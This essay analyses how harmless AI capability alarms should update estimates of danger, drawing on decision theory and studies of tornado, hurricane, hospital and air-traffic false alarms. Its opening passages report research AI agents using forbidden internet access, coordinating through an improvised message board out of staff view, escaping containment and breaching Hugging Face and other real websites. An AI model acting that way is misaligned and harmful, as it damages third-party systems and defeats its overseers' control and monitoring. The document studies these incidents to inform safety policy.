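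OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Both claims come from tests run after the incident, and OpenAI had already used lessons from its investigation to improve the monitors, so the claims may somewhat overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. A more direct test supports the idea that the danger was already present in Sol. When OpenAI recreated the conditions with decoy targets, Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

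One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent, a model working through a task on its own, using forbidden internet access and a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with each other. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed one route out and later rebuilt the affected service. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed, and the agents soon found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this delay. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals, though not capability alarms, should have triggered an earlier response.

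The break-in also counts as a miss if the research model had reached Critical, because no alarm had fired. The model helped to find unknown flaws and exploit them without human direction, which resembles the definition of Critical. But that definition requires success against many hardened critical systems, and the agents had pooled their discoveries, so the result may overstate what one agent could do alone. If the model was only High, then a High model can do more damage inside a company than OpenAI had allowed for in its framework. Either possibility is a reason to be careful about treating OpenAI's earlier High alarm as excessive.

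After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also breached real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. According to thezvi, a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases and hacked real websites in three of them. Anthropic had not noticed any of this before the search. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

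## How much should harmless alarms lower the estimate of danger?

Harmless alarms are evidence that alarms carry little risk, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the risk being considered. Ten harmless alarms in a row nearly rule out a 30% chance of catastrophe per alarm but hardly count against a 1% chance, which can be enough to justify acting.

### When an unlikely danger justifies acting

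Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning. Let p be the probability of harm if nobody acts, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C / L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers stay away when a wolf comes. They assume that a response costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and that an attack costs $600, the value of three sheep. C/L is then 0.1, so the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if he judges the odds perfectly, as many as nine in ten of his calls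 could be false alarms.

If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%. If every alarm carries exactly that risk, a company should expect 99 of 100 to be harmless even if it does nothing. The harmless share is lower when some alarms are more serious. In one of Roulston and Smith's examples, forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and only about half of the warnings issued at a 1% threshold are false alarms.

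The cost-loss rule requires a probability of harm, which a capability alarm doesn't provide, so someone must estimate how likely a model with the ability is to cause harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on what a model can do, and suggests using the first to help set the second. L should include only the harm that safeguards would prevent. If safeguards would prevent half the harm, L is halved and the threshold doubles.

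### What ten harmless alarms show

If every alarm carries the same risk p of harm and the outcomes are independent, the probability that n alarms all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per alarm | 3 harmless alarms | 10 harmless alarms | 50 harmless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

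Bayes' rule shows how much harmless alarms should lower an estimate of danger. It multiplies the prior odds between two theories by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each theory. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alarms carry a 1% risk or a 30% risk. Ten harmless alarms are 32 times as probable if the risk is 1%, so the probability that the risk is 30% falls from 50% to 3%. The estimated risk of the next alarm, averaged over both theories, falls from 15.5% to 1.9%.

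That is a large drop, and anyone who initially expected alarms to end in disaster often should lower their estimate that much. But 1.9% is still above a 1% threshold, so the company should act on the eleventh alarm too.

Small risks are much harder to rule out. If the risk per alarm is either 1% or zero, again at even odds, ten harmless alarms lower the probability that it is 1% only from 50% to 47.5%. Halving the odds would take 69 harmless alarms.

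Another method gives an upper bound on the risk without requiring any opinion beforehand. It looks for the value of p at which n harmless alarms in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten harmless alarms, the upper limit on the risk per alarm is about 26%, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients estimate the upper limit of its risk as about 3/n, where n is the number of patients. By that shortcut, a company would need about 300 harmless alarms to bring the limit down to 1%. None of the five notable alarms from 2025 and 2026 has led to harm on the scale that companies most fear, but five such alarms are compatible with a risk of up to 45% per alarm.

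This doesn't mean that 45% is a sensible estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using such bounds when better information is available. Their example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had no such reaction. The shortcut gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old agent's record, allow for some doubt, and estimate the risk at 0.022%.

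How far harmless alarms should lower the estimate of danger depends heavily on how firmly a company holds its starting estimate. We can model that estimate as if it came from k earlier alarms. After n harmless alarms, the new estimate is the old one multiplied by k/(k + n). If a company's estimate of 3% is worth 100 earlier alarms, ten harmless ones lower it to 2.7%. If the estimate is a rough guess worth only ten earlier alarms, the same ten harmless ones lower it to 1.5%. Most estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are closer to rough guesses, so the sceptic is right that harmless alarms should lower them noticeably.

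### A good test can still give mostly false alarms

Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. The false alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are wrong, is therefore 98 out of 116, or about 84%, even though the false positive rate is only 10%.

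The test sorts the models well. A model that it flags has a 16% probability of being dangerous, compared with about 0.2% for one that it clears, so at a threshold of 1% the company should act on every alarm and on none of the passes. People who hear about every alarm but never count the models that passed could easily conclude that the test is useless.

Winkler and colleagues analysed a more extreme medical case. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. It was the screening programme's first positive, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Combining the programme's record with medical advice, they put the false positive rate at one in 14,000. Because the disorder affects only about one baby in 250,000, the probability that Casey had it was still only 5.3%.

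How high should the alarm threshold be on a test like this? Signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on noisy evidence, gives an answer. In the notation of Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, α is the share of cases that are dangerous. The value of each outcome is h for detecting a danger, m for missing one, j for clearing a safe case, and a for a false alarm, with losses as negative numbers. The company should raise an alarm at any test score that dangerous models produce at least β times as often as safe ones, where

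β = [(1 − α) / α] × [(j − a) / (h − m)]

The first bracket is the odds that a model is safe before anyone tests it. The second compares the harm caused by a false alarm with the harm prevented by a detection. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) also explains the best threshold as a product of prior odds and payoffs.

The cost-loss rule is the special case in which clearing a safe model loses nothing, any alarm loses C, and a miss loses L, so the second bracket becomes C/(L − C). If 2% of models are dangerous and L is 100 times C, then β is 49 × 1/99, or about 0.49. The company should then raise an alarm even at a score that safe models produce twice as often as dangerous ones. If L is only ten times C, β rises to 5.4, and the company should require much stronger evidence of danger before raising an alarm.

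False alarms can legitimately raise the threshold through α. If careful follow-up shows that only 1% of models are dangerous, β doubles from about 0.5 to 1. But the follow-up has to be independent. Swets, Dawes and Monahan warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) that a test's result must not help determine the truth used to score that test. A company that only repeats the same quiz therefore has little evidence that the alarm was false.

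Raising the threshold also means missing more real dangers, and only better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms at once. Swets and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with breast cancer screening. If doctors investigate whenever the chance of cancer is at least 2%, they might find 95% of cancers and alarm 50% of healthy women. At a threshold of 5%, they would alarm only 20% of healthy women but find only 80% of cancers, missing four times as many.

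### Why past alarms are a poor sample

The calculations for ten harmless alarms treat them like ten tosses of the same coin. This is a poor description of AI, mainly because each new model is more capable than the last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to slow AI development, uses a hazard of roughly this form:

λ = (A + B) × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which catastrophic failures or losses of control occur. A is the part of the hazard that comes from how capable the best models are, and B is the part that comes from how fast they are improving. S is accumulated safety knowledge, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. With the study's assumed values, a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard by 0.36. If A + B triples in the same year, the hazard rises slightly despite that research.

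The danger can therefore grow even while every alarm proves harmless. Suppose the risk is 0.05% at the first alarm and doubles with each one after that. The chance that the first ten all pass without harm is 57%, so such a record would be unsurprising, even though the risk at the eleventh alarm is 51%.

Safeguards also make harmless alarms weaker evidence about the model itself. Suppose a model without safeguards would cause harm in 30% of alarms, and safeguards prevent 95% of that harm. The remaining risk is 1.5% per alarm, so the chance that ten alarms all prove harmless is 86%, compared with 3% without safeguards. A company with this record has some evidence that its models are safe with the safeguards on, but almost none about what would happen if it removed them.

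A sceptic could object that ten is the wrong number of trials, because each alarm was followed by months of use by many people, any of whom could have caused harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts individual queries in this way for ordinary safety failures, multiplying the chance of failure per query by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents.

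A large count of harmless conversations is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model in a year and no catastrophe follows. By the 3/n shortcut, the risk per conversation is at most three in a billion. But if people have another billion conversations next year, that limit still allows for three catastrophes. Dividing the year into more trials lowers the limit on risk per trial but raises the number of future trials by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The reassurance depends on how much use the record covers compared with the use still to come. Most conversations are also irrelevant to the estimate, because only a few people have both the skill and the wish to do serious harm, and nobody knows how many of them have tried.

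The same dispute has arisen over cyberattacks. Eric Jardine argued that cyberspace was safer than people thought, because attacks should be measured against the growing size of the internet. The security researcher Dan Geer, writing for the computing association USENIX (2015), agrees that a bare count of attacks is misleading, but doubts that anyone can count the opportunities for harm. He adds that a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety when rare, very large events cause most of the damage.

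Geer's example is from September 2001, when a fast-spreading virus called Nimda was installing backdoors in computers across the internet. An older virus, which made modems repeatedly dial the American emergency number, was still available online. Geer believes that someone could have combined the two and shut down emergency calls nationwide, and that only luck prevented it. This is his reconstruction, and the attack might have failed for reasons he doesn't consider. If he is right, though, the quiet years before 2001 were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

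Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to limit the chance of a type of failure testers have not yet seen, but its basic version requires testers to draw cases independently from a fixed distribution. New models and users change that distribution. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that guarantees based on clean test records depend on assumptions that audits do not check.

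Direct evidence of an ability is usually far more informative than a harmless alarm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers tests in which people try to make a model behave harmfully. When the harm is rare, testers are almost as likely to find none in a less safe model as in a safer one. A harmful result that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds of danger by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would produce a false finding. If ε is 5%, the odds rise twentyfold. Ten harmless alarms lower the odds of a 1% risk per alarm, relative to no risk, by a factor of only 1.1.

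### The case for tolerating false alarms

Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, argues in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* that people are far too afraid of raising false alarms. If losing the flock is 100 times worse than responding to an alarm, it is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. She notes that the boy in the fable was lying, but people now use "crying wolf" for honest warnings that turn out to be unnecessary. She thinks this makes people who see real risks from AI keep quiet, because they assume they can warn only once.

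Even when someone is right about the risk of an unlikely disaster, the disaster usually won't happen. Grace recognizes that this could excuse any number of bad warnings, so she proposes collecting detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

One commenter on her post replied that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different stakes. He might lose 100 times the cost of a response, while they might lose only ten times. Responding to a twentieth false alarm could then be worthwhile for him but not for them. In AI the company probably has less at stake than others do, because it pays for the delay while other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose acting costs a company $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the danger is real. Acting is then worthwhile for society if the probability of danger is above 1%. If only $10 million of the damage would fall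 on the company, acting is worthwhile for the company only above 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes a similar disagreement over when outside auditors should examine a company, since some people are more concerned about unnecessary audits and others about missed dangers.

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander focuses on dangers that grow. He imagines a doctor warning a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe, then giving the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose and is fine, decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill, so the three safe doses didn't refute the warnings.

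Alexander also gives an example with a small risk. Suppose it is equally likely that each new weapon the United States sends to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike or that none of them carries any. After three deliveries without a strike, the probability of the 2% theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%. He thinks AI is similar. It would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so it is reasonable to check each more powerful model, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

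His argument shows that harmless alarms need not make the next one safer, but we can still learn from them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes dangerous at one of the next ten steps in capability, with each step equally likely, and a 50% chance that it happens later or never. The risk at the first step is 5%. After nine harmless steps, the probability that the danger lies within the ten has fallen from 50% to about 9%. All of that 9% now falls on the tenth step, so that step is riskier than the first one was. It is therefore reasonable to worry less about the ten steps as a whole without relaxing at the tenth.

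The example also depends on the danger lying at some definite point on the scale. Alexander accepts that many warnings are different, and invents Penny Panic, who predicts before every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so repeated failures should discredit her, and quickly if she claimed to be nearly sure. If a listener gives equal weight to Penny's estimate of 90% and to a tiny estimate of their own, the average is 45%. After three Republican terms in which democracy survives, it should fall to 0.09%.

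### A poor record, enormous losses and lost trust

Penny's record is so damaging because her claims are strong. Capability alarms are harder to judge, because a company that "cannot rule out" a danger may think there is a 1% chance or a 60% chance that it is real. Unless the company gives a number, nobody can tell whether ten harmless alarms are what it should have expected or a sign that its estimates are poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the dangers turn out to be real.

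Estimates of danger are easy to score if they are stated as probabilities. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues) assesses rain forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. After ten harmless alarms, someone who gave each a 30% chance of being dangerous scores 0.09, and someone who said 1% scores 0.0001. Ten harmless alarms do little to distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, because both forecasters expected that result. It would be more useful to score claims that are settled more often, such as whether a model will pass a harder test or whether its successor will reach the critical level within a year.

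A sceptic could object that a large enough loss justifies any alarm. If L is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million, and it would take about three million harmless alarms to bring the upper bound that low, so no realistic record could count against the warning. This objection is serious when someone chooses L after the alarm, or multiplies an unlimited loss by a probability nobody can estimate.

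This argument has much less force when the company commits to its figures in advance. Economou and colleagues argue that an agency that cannot put numbers on losses has no right to issue warnings. That seems too strict for new dangers, where rough ranges may be the best anyone can do, but the company should publish those ranges. Suppose safeguards would prevent $200 billion of damage and acting costs $200 million. The threshold for acting is then a 0.1% probability of danger, which is low, but critics can dispute each number. The cost of acting should also include harm that the response itself causes, such as delays to people who use the model to defend computer systems. The opposite mistake is to demand near-certainty. A commenter on Grace's blog calls this a reversal of Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God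 exists.

False alarms may also weaken later responses, and this cost belongs in the formula. Let D be the expected future loss from one more false alarm. Acting now costs C, plus D if the alarm turns out to be false, which has probability 1 − p. Doing nothing costs pL on average, as before. The company should therefore act when

p > (C + D) / (L + D)

Suppose C is 1, L is 100, and one real danger is still to come. If a false alarm now makes people two percentage points less likely to respond to that danger, D is about 2. The probability at which acting makes sense then rises from 1% to 2.9%, so a modest loss of trust can nearly triple it.

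Roulston and Smith define a response rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. The expected cost of warning them is qC + (1 − q)pL. If q is constant, the best threshold is still C/L, because people who ignore every warning will do so wherever the threshold is. The threshold should change only if fewer false alarms would make people respond more. To model this, they set q equal to tᵏ, where t is the warning threshold and k measures how intolerant people are of false alarms.

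With a C/L of 0.01, k at about 0.2, and confident forecasts fairly common, they find that the best threshold is about 0.30. At that threshold 79% of people would respond, compared with only 40% at a threshold of 0.01, and the average cost is less than half as high. But when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rarely issued. AI catastrophes may be closer to this case.

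Roulston and Smith chose their formula for q as an illustration and acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood. They would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and let each user decide when to act. An AI company can follow only part of this advice, because it is usually both the forecaster and the first user. It can decide that its own staff will respond to the next alarm however many earlier ones were harmless, which lowers D without raising the threshold. It has much less control over whether customers, rivals and governments will keep taking its alarms seriously.

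## Do false alarms make people respond less to the next one?

Sometimes they do, though usually by less than the fable of the shepherd boy suggests. Researchers call this drop in response the cry wolf effect. In laboratory experiments for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then made it again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. Emergency planners have worried ever since that too many warnings make the public complacent. But fear is only one reason people act, so Breznitz's results don't show whether people with a real decision to make would ignore the next warning.

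### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are a good case to study because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period.

The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after allowing for factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. However, the study did not observe how people responded to the warnings, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways that the model leaves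 out.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything in response to the recent warning. The regression implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

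These people did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the ratio people perceived, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether they acted. If false alarms changed behaviour, they did not do so by making people consciously think that warnings were unreliable.

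*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such change in behaviour. The researchers ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of warnings in each person's county. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The actual figure was about 87%, and respondents' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratio in their county. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people had acted on a past warning.

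People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. That is hard to explain as cause and effect, but people who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. Lim and colleagues also mention a study of students in Nebraska that found the opposite, so how common people think false alarms are is a poor guide to whether they will act.

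### Why the tornado studies disagree

Lim and colleagues' surveys were large enough that chance alone probably does not explain why they missed the effect. Their two regressions are compatible with anything from roughly a 6% drop to a 15% rise in the odds of acting, on the same scale as the 18% drop.

The weak point may be the earlier study, whose 804 respondents came from only 17 events, so it could compare at most about 17 false alarm ratios. Anything else that differed between those counties, such as how people heard the warning or how many had a basement, could have produced the pattern. Trainor and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this, and without one their result looks more certain than it is. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and people over 65 made up 31% of the sample, more than twice their share of the population.

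Lim and colleagues' study has a different weakness: it asked people to recall a past warning that could have been months or years old, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. The counties studied also had very high false alarm ratios, with about 30% of respondents living where every warning in five years had been false. A rise from 85% to 95% may matter little to someone who has hardly ever seen a warning come true, even if a rise from 40% to 80% would matter a lot.

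The studies also measured different outcomes. If a few people react a minute late, deaths could rise without any change in a survey that asks only whether people reacted. The findings of Simmons and Sutter and of Lim and colleagues could therefore both be right, but none of these studies measured delay. Some evidence comes from Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed 158 people in 2011 despite timely and accurate warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported the weather service's finding that frequent sirens had desensitised residents.

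Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to a weaker response to future warnings. However, the study measured what people said they would do after a hypothetical warning, which is weaker evidence than what they do after a real one. Together, the tornado studies make a modest cry wolf effect plausible, but they do not establish one.

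### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

Leaving home for a hurricane is far more disruptive than sheltering from a tornado, so people might lose patience with false alarms sooner. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports interviews with 271 residents of two coastal towns, conducted outside grocery and discount stores less than two weeks after Fran.

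More people left for Hurricane Fran than for Hurricane Bertha, 60% compared with 42%. Fran was the stronger hurricane, so this does not show that the false alarm over Bertha made people more cautious. But 76% did the same thing both times, and few people mentioned earlier false alarms as a reason for staying. When Dow and Cutter asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would not leave. Most of these people had stayed for both storms, and their most common reason was that they thought their homes were safe.

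Dow concluded that false alarms had hardly changed people's decisions, but that the credibility of government officials had dropped significantly. Residents judged the media, particularly the Weather Channel, more reliable than the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. They wanted to know how strong the storm was, where it was heading and how likely it was to hit them.

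That second finding is less secure than the first, because Dow and Cutter did not measure officials' credibility before Bertha. The study also covers only two alarms, and both storms did serious damage nearby. Residents could see on television that the danger had been real and had struck elsewhere. People might be less forgiving of a false alarm if they saw no such evidence of danger.

### What happens when a warning states a probability

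In field studies, it is hard to separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided this problem with an experiment. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Not salting cost nothing if the night stayed above freezing, but $5,000 if it didn't, so salting made sense whenever the probability of frost was at least 20%.

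A computer aid advised the students whether to salt. The researchers varied the number of false alarms by changing the probability of frost at which the aid recommended salting. They also told half of the advised students the probability of frost. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the detailed results for 354 students, including a group that received no advice. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6, and cost is the average expected cost per night of a student's decisions. The lowest achievable cost was $920.

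| Aid advises salt at | False alarm ratio | Trust, advice only | Trust, with probability | Cost, advice only | Cost, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.3 | 2.4 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.4 | 2.8 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | 2.8 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.6 | 2.9 | $1,042 | $997 |

The cry wolf effect appeared among students whose aid gave the most false alarms. They followed its advice less and made worse decisions. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes the effect as moderate and quotes the researchers calling this the first evidence they knew of from a controlled weather experiment. Lowering the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

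Stating the probability helped much more. Among students whose aid gave the best advice, which was to salt when the chance of frost reached 20%, stating the probability closed almost half the gap between their average cost and the lowest achievable cost. These students also followed the advice more often. One reason may be that a false alarm looks less like a mistake to someone who knew there was a 70% chance of no frost.

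Trust was a poor measure of how good the advice was. Students tended to trust an aid more when it gave fewer false alarms, even if it warned only when frost was at least 40% likely. Following that aid's advice exactly would have left a student with nothing, compared with $15,000 for the best aid. An organisation that cuts its false alarms may therefore become more trusted while giving worse warnings.

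A second experiment, reported in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also found that people were more likely to take the protective action when forecasts gave probabilities than when they gave flat recommendations. The cry wolf effect was stronger for flat recommendations because they implied a certainty that the forecaster did not have. Forecasts with both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how risk informed the recommendation was not an adequate substitute for giving the probabilities.

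Unlikely dangers are an exception. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, the penalty meant that salting made economic sense once the probability reached about 17%. But when it was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the number salted less often than students who saw only a predicted temperature, apparently because a one-in-five chance sounded too small to act on. LeClerc considers comparing the risk with its usual level, for example by stating that the odds of extreme cold are six times greater than on a typical winter night. This can draw attention to a rare danger, but LeClerc warns that it may also make people take unnecessary precautions.

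### Hospital monitors and air traffic control

Intensive care staff receive alarms far more often than residents of tornado-prone counties do. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes.

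Specially trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Almost half of these alarms came from a single patient whose weak electrical signal confused the monitor, so the figure might be quite different in another month. Even true alarms often didn't require treatment. With one unusual patient excluded, only 12 of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, were for episodes that lasted long enough to need it.

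Staff become so used to alarms that they respond late or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

It is easy to believe that nurses respond less when they hear so many alarms, but Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not responses. Reviews and surveys since 2020 have not filled the gap:

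- *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review from 2020, gives a range of 85% to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. It also reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.
- *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers generally expect more alarms to mean more fatigue, but lack evidence on how strong the link is and do not agree on how to measure fatigue.
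- *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Disbelief may not be the main reason hospital nurses fail to respond to alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, notes that one nurse often looks after several patients and must choose between alarms that sound at the same time. Even a nurse who believed every alarm would have to leave some unanswered.

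Air traffic controllers also face frequent false alarms, but they seem to cope better. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these included true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict coming on their screens.

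An apparent cry wolf effect can therefore be good judgement. People lose nothing by ignoring a false alarm after they have checked it, but harm comes when they stop checking.

### What decides the size of the effect

The effect of false alarms may depend on how often alarms come. Concern is strongest about hospitals, where alarms are almost constant. Hurricane and tornado warnings are much rarer. Counties averaged about 13 tornado warnings each over the five years that Lim and colleagues studied, so people have months to forget a false alarm before the next one. In the salting experiment, students went through 60 nights in one sitting and saw the result of each, which made it much easier to learn that the advice was often wrong.

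**Explaining why an alarm was false is sensible but largely untested.** No official system tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few thought forecasters were lying. An explanation would probably move some people from the second view to the first. But neither view predicted whether people had acted on the recent warning, and none of these studies tested the effect of explaining a false alarm afterwards.

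**Time and money spent responding.** People need to shelter only briefly during each tornado warning, but *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. People should be less willing to respond to a doubtful alarm when responding takes more time or money, whether or not earlier alarms were false. One reason, according to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, is that people often risk a larger loss to avoid a smaller, certain one. The South Carolina study is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, since evacuation is expensive and false alarms hardly changed people's plans.

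**Whether people can check for themselves** may matter most. Controllers had their screens and coastal residents had the Weather Channel, and both groups seem to have judged the new danger mainly on current evidence. People who cannot check have to rely on the source's reputation. Lim and colleagues cite laboratory work by Bliss which found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is, so a long run of false alarms should lower the response of people who cannot check.

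These comparisons are rough because hospitals, hurricanes and aircraft differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary one factor at a time, as the salting experiment did with the false alarm ratio.

### How far this carries over to AI

The kind of alarm fatigue seen in hospitals is unlikely to be a problem for capability alarms because they are infrequent. The five notable ones from 2025 and 2026 came from three companies over about 17 months. Fatigue could affect staff who review alerts from systems that monitor AI agents, since those alerts may be far more frequent, but that is a different danger from a company that stops believing its own capability tests.

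The company is usually the first to receive its own alarm, and its position is closest to that of an air traffic controller because it has the model and can test it again. That should protect against the cry wolf effect, as long as staff keep looking at the new evidence instead of assuming that this alarm will end like the last one. But feedback is much slower than in air traffic control. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm the alarm over Astra, and Anthropic's 2025 alarm over Claude Opus 4 is still unresolved. Staff therefore have little opportunity to learn whether alarms are usually right or usually false.

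The cost of a delay threatens the company's response more than disbelief in the alarm does. The company pays for a delay that mostly protects other people, so managers could fully believe an alarm and still want to avoid the delay. Better tests and fewer false alarms would not remove that motive, which is one reason organisations can drift from their own safety rules even when nobody doubts the warnings.

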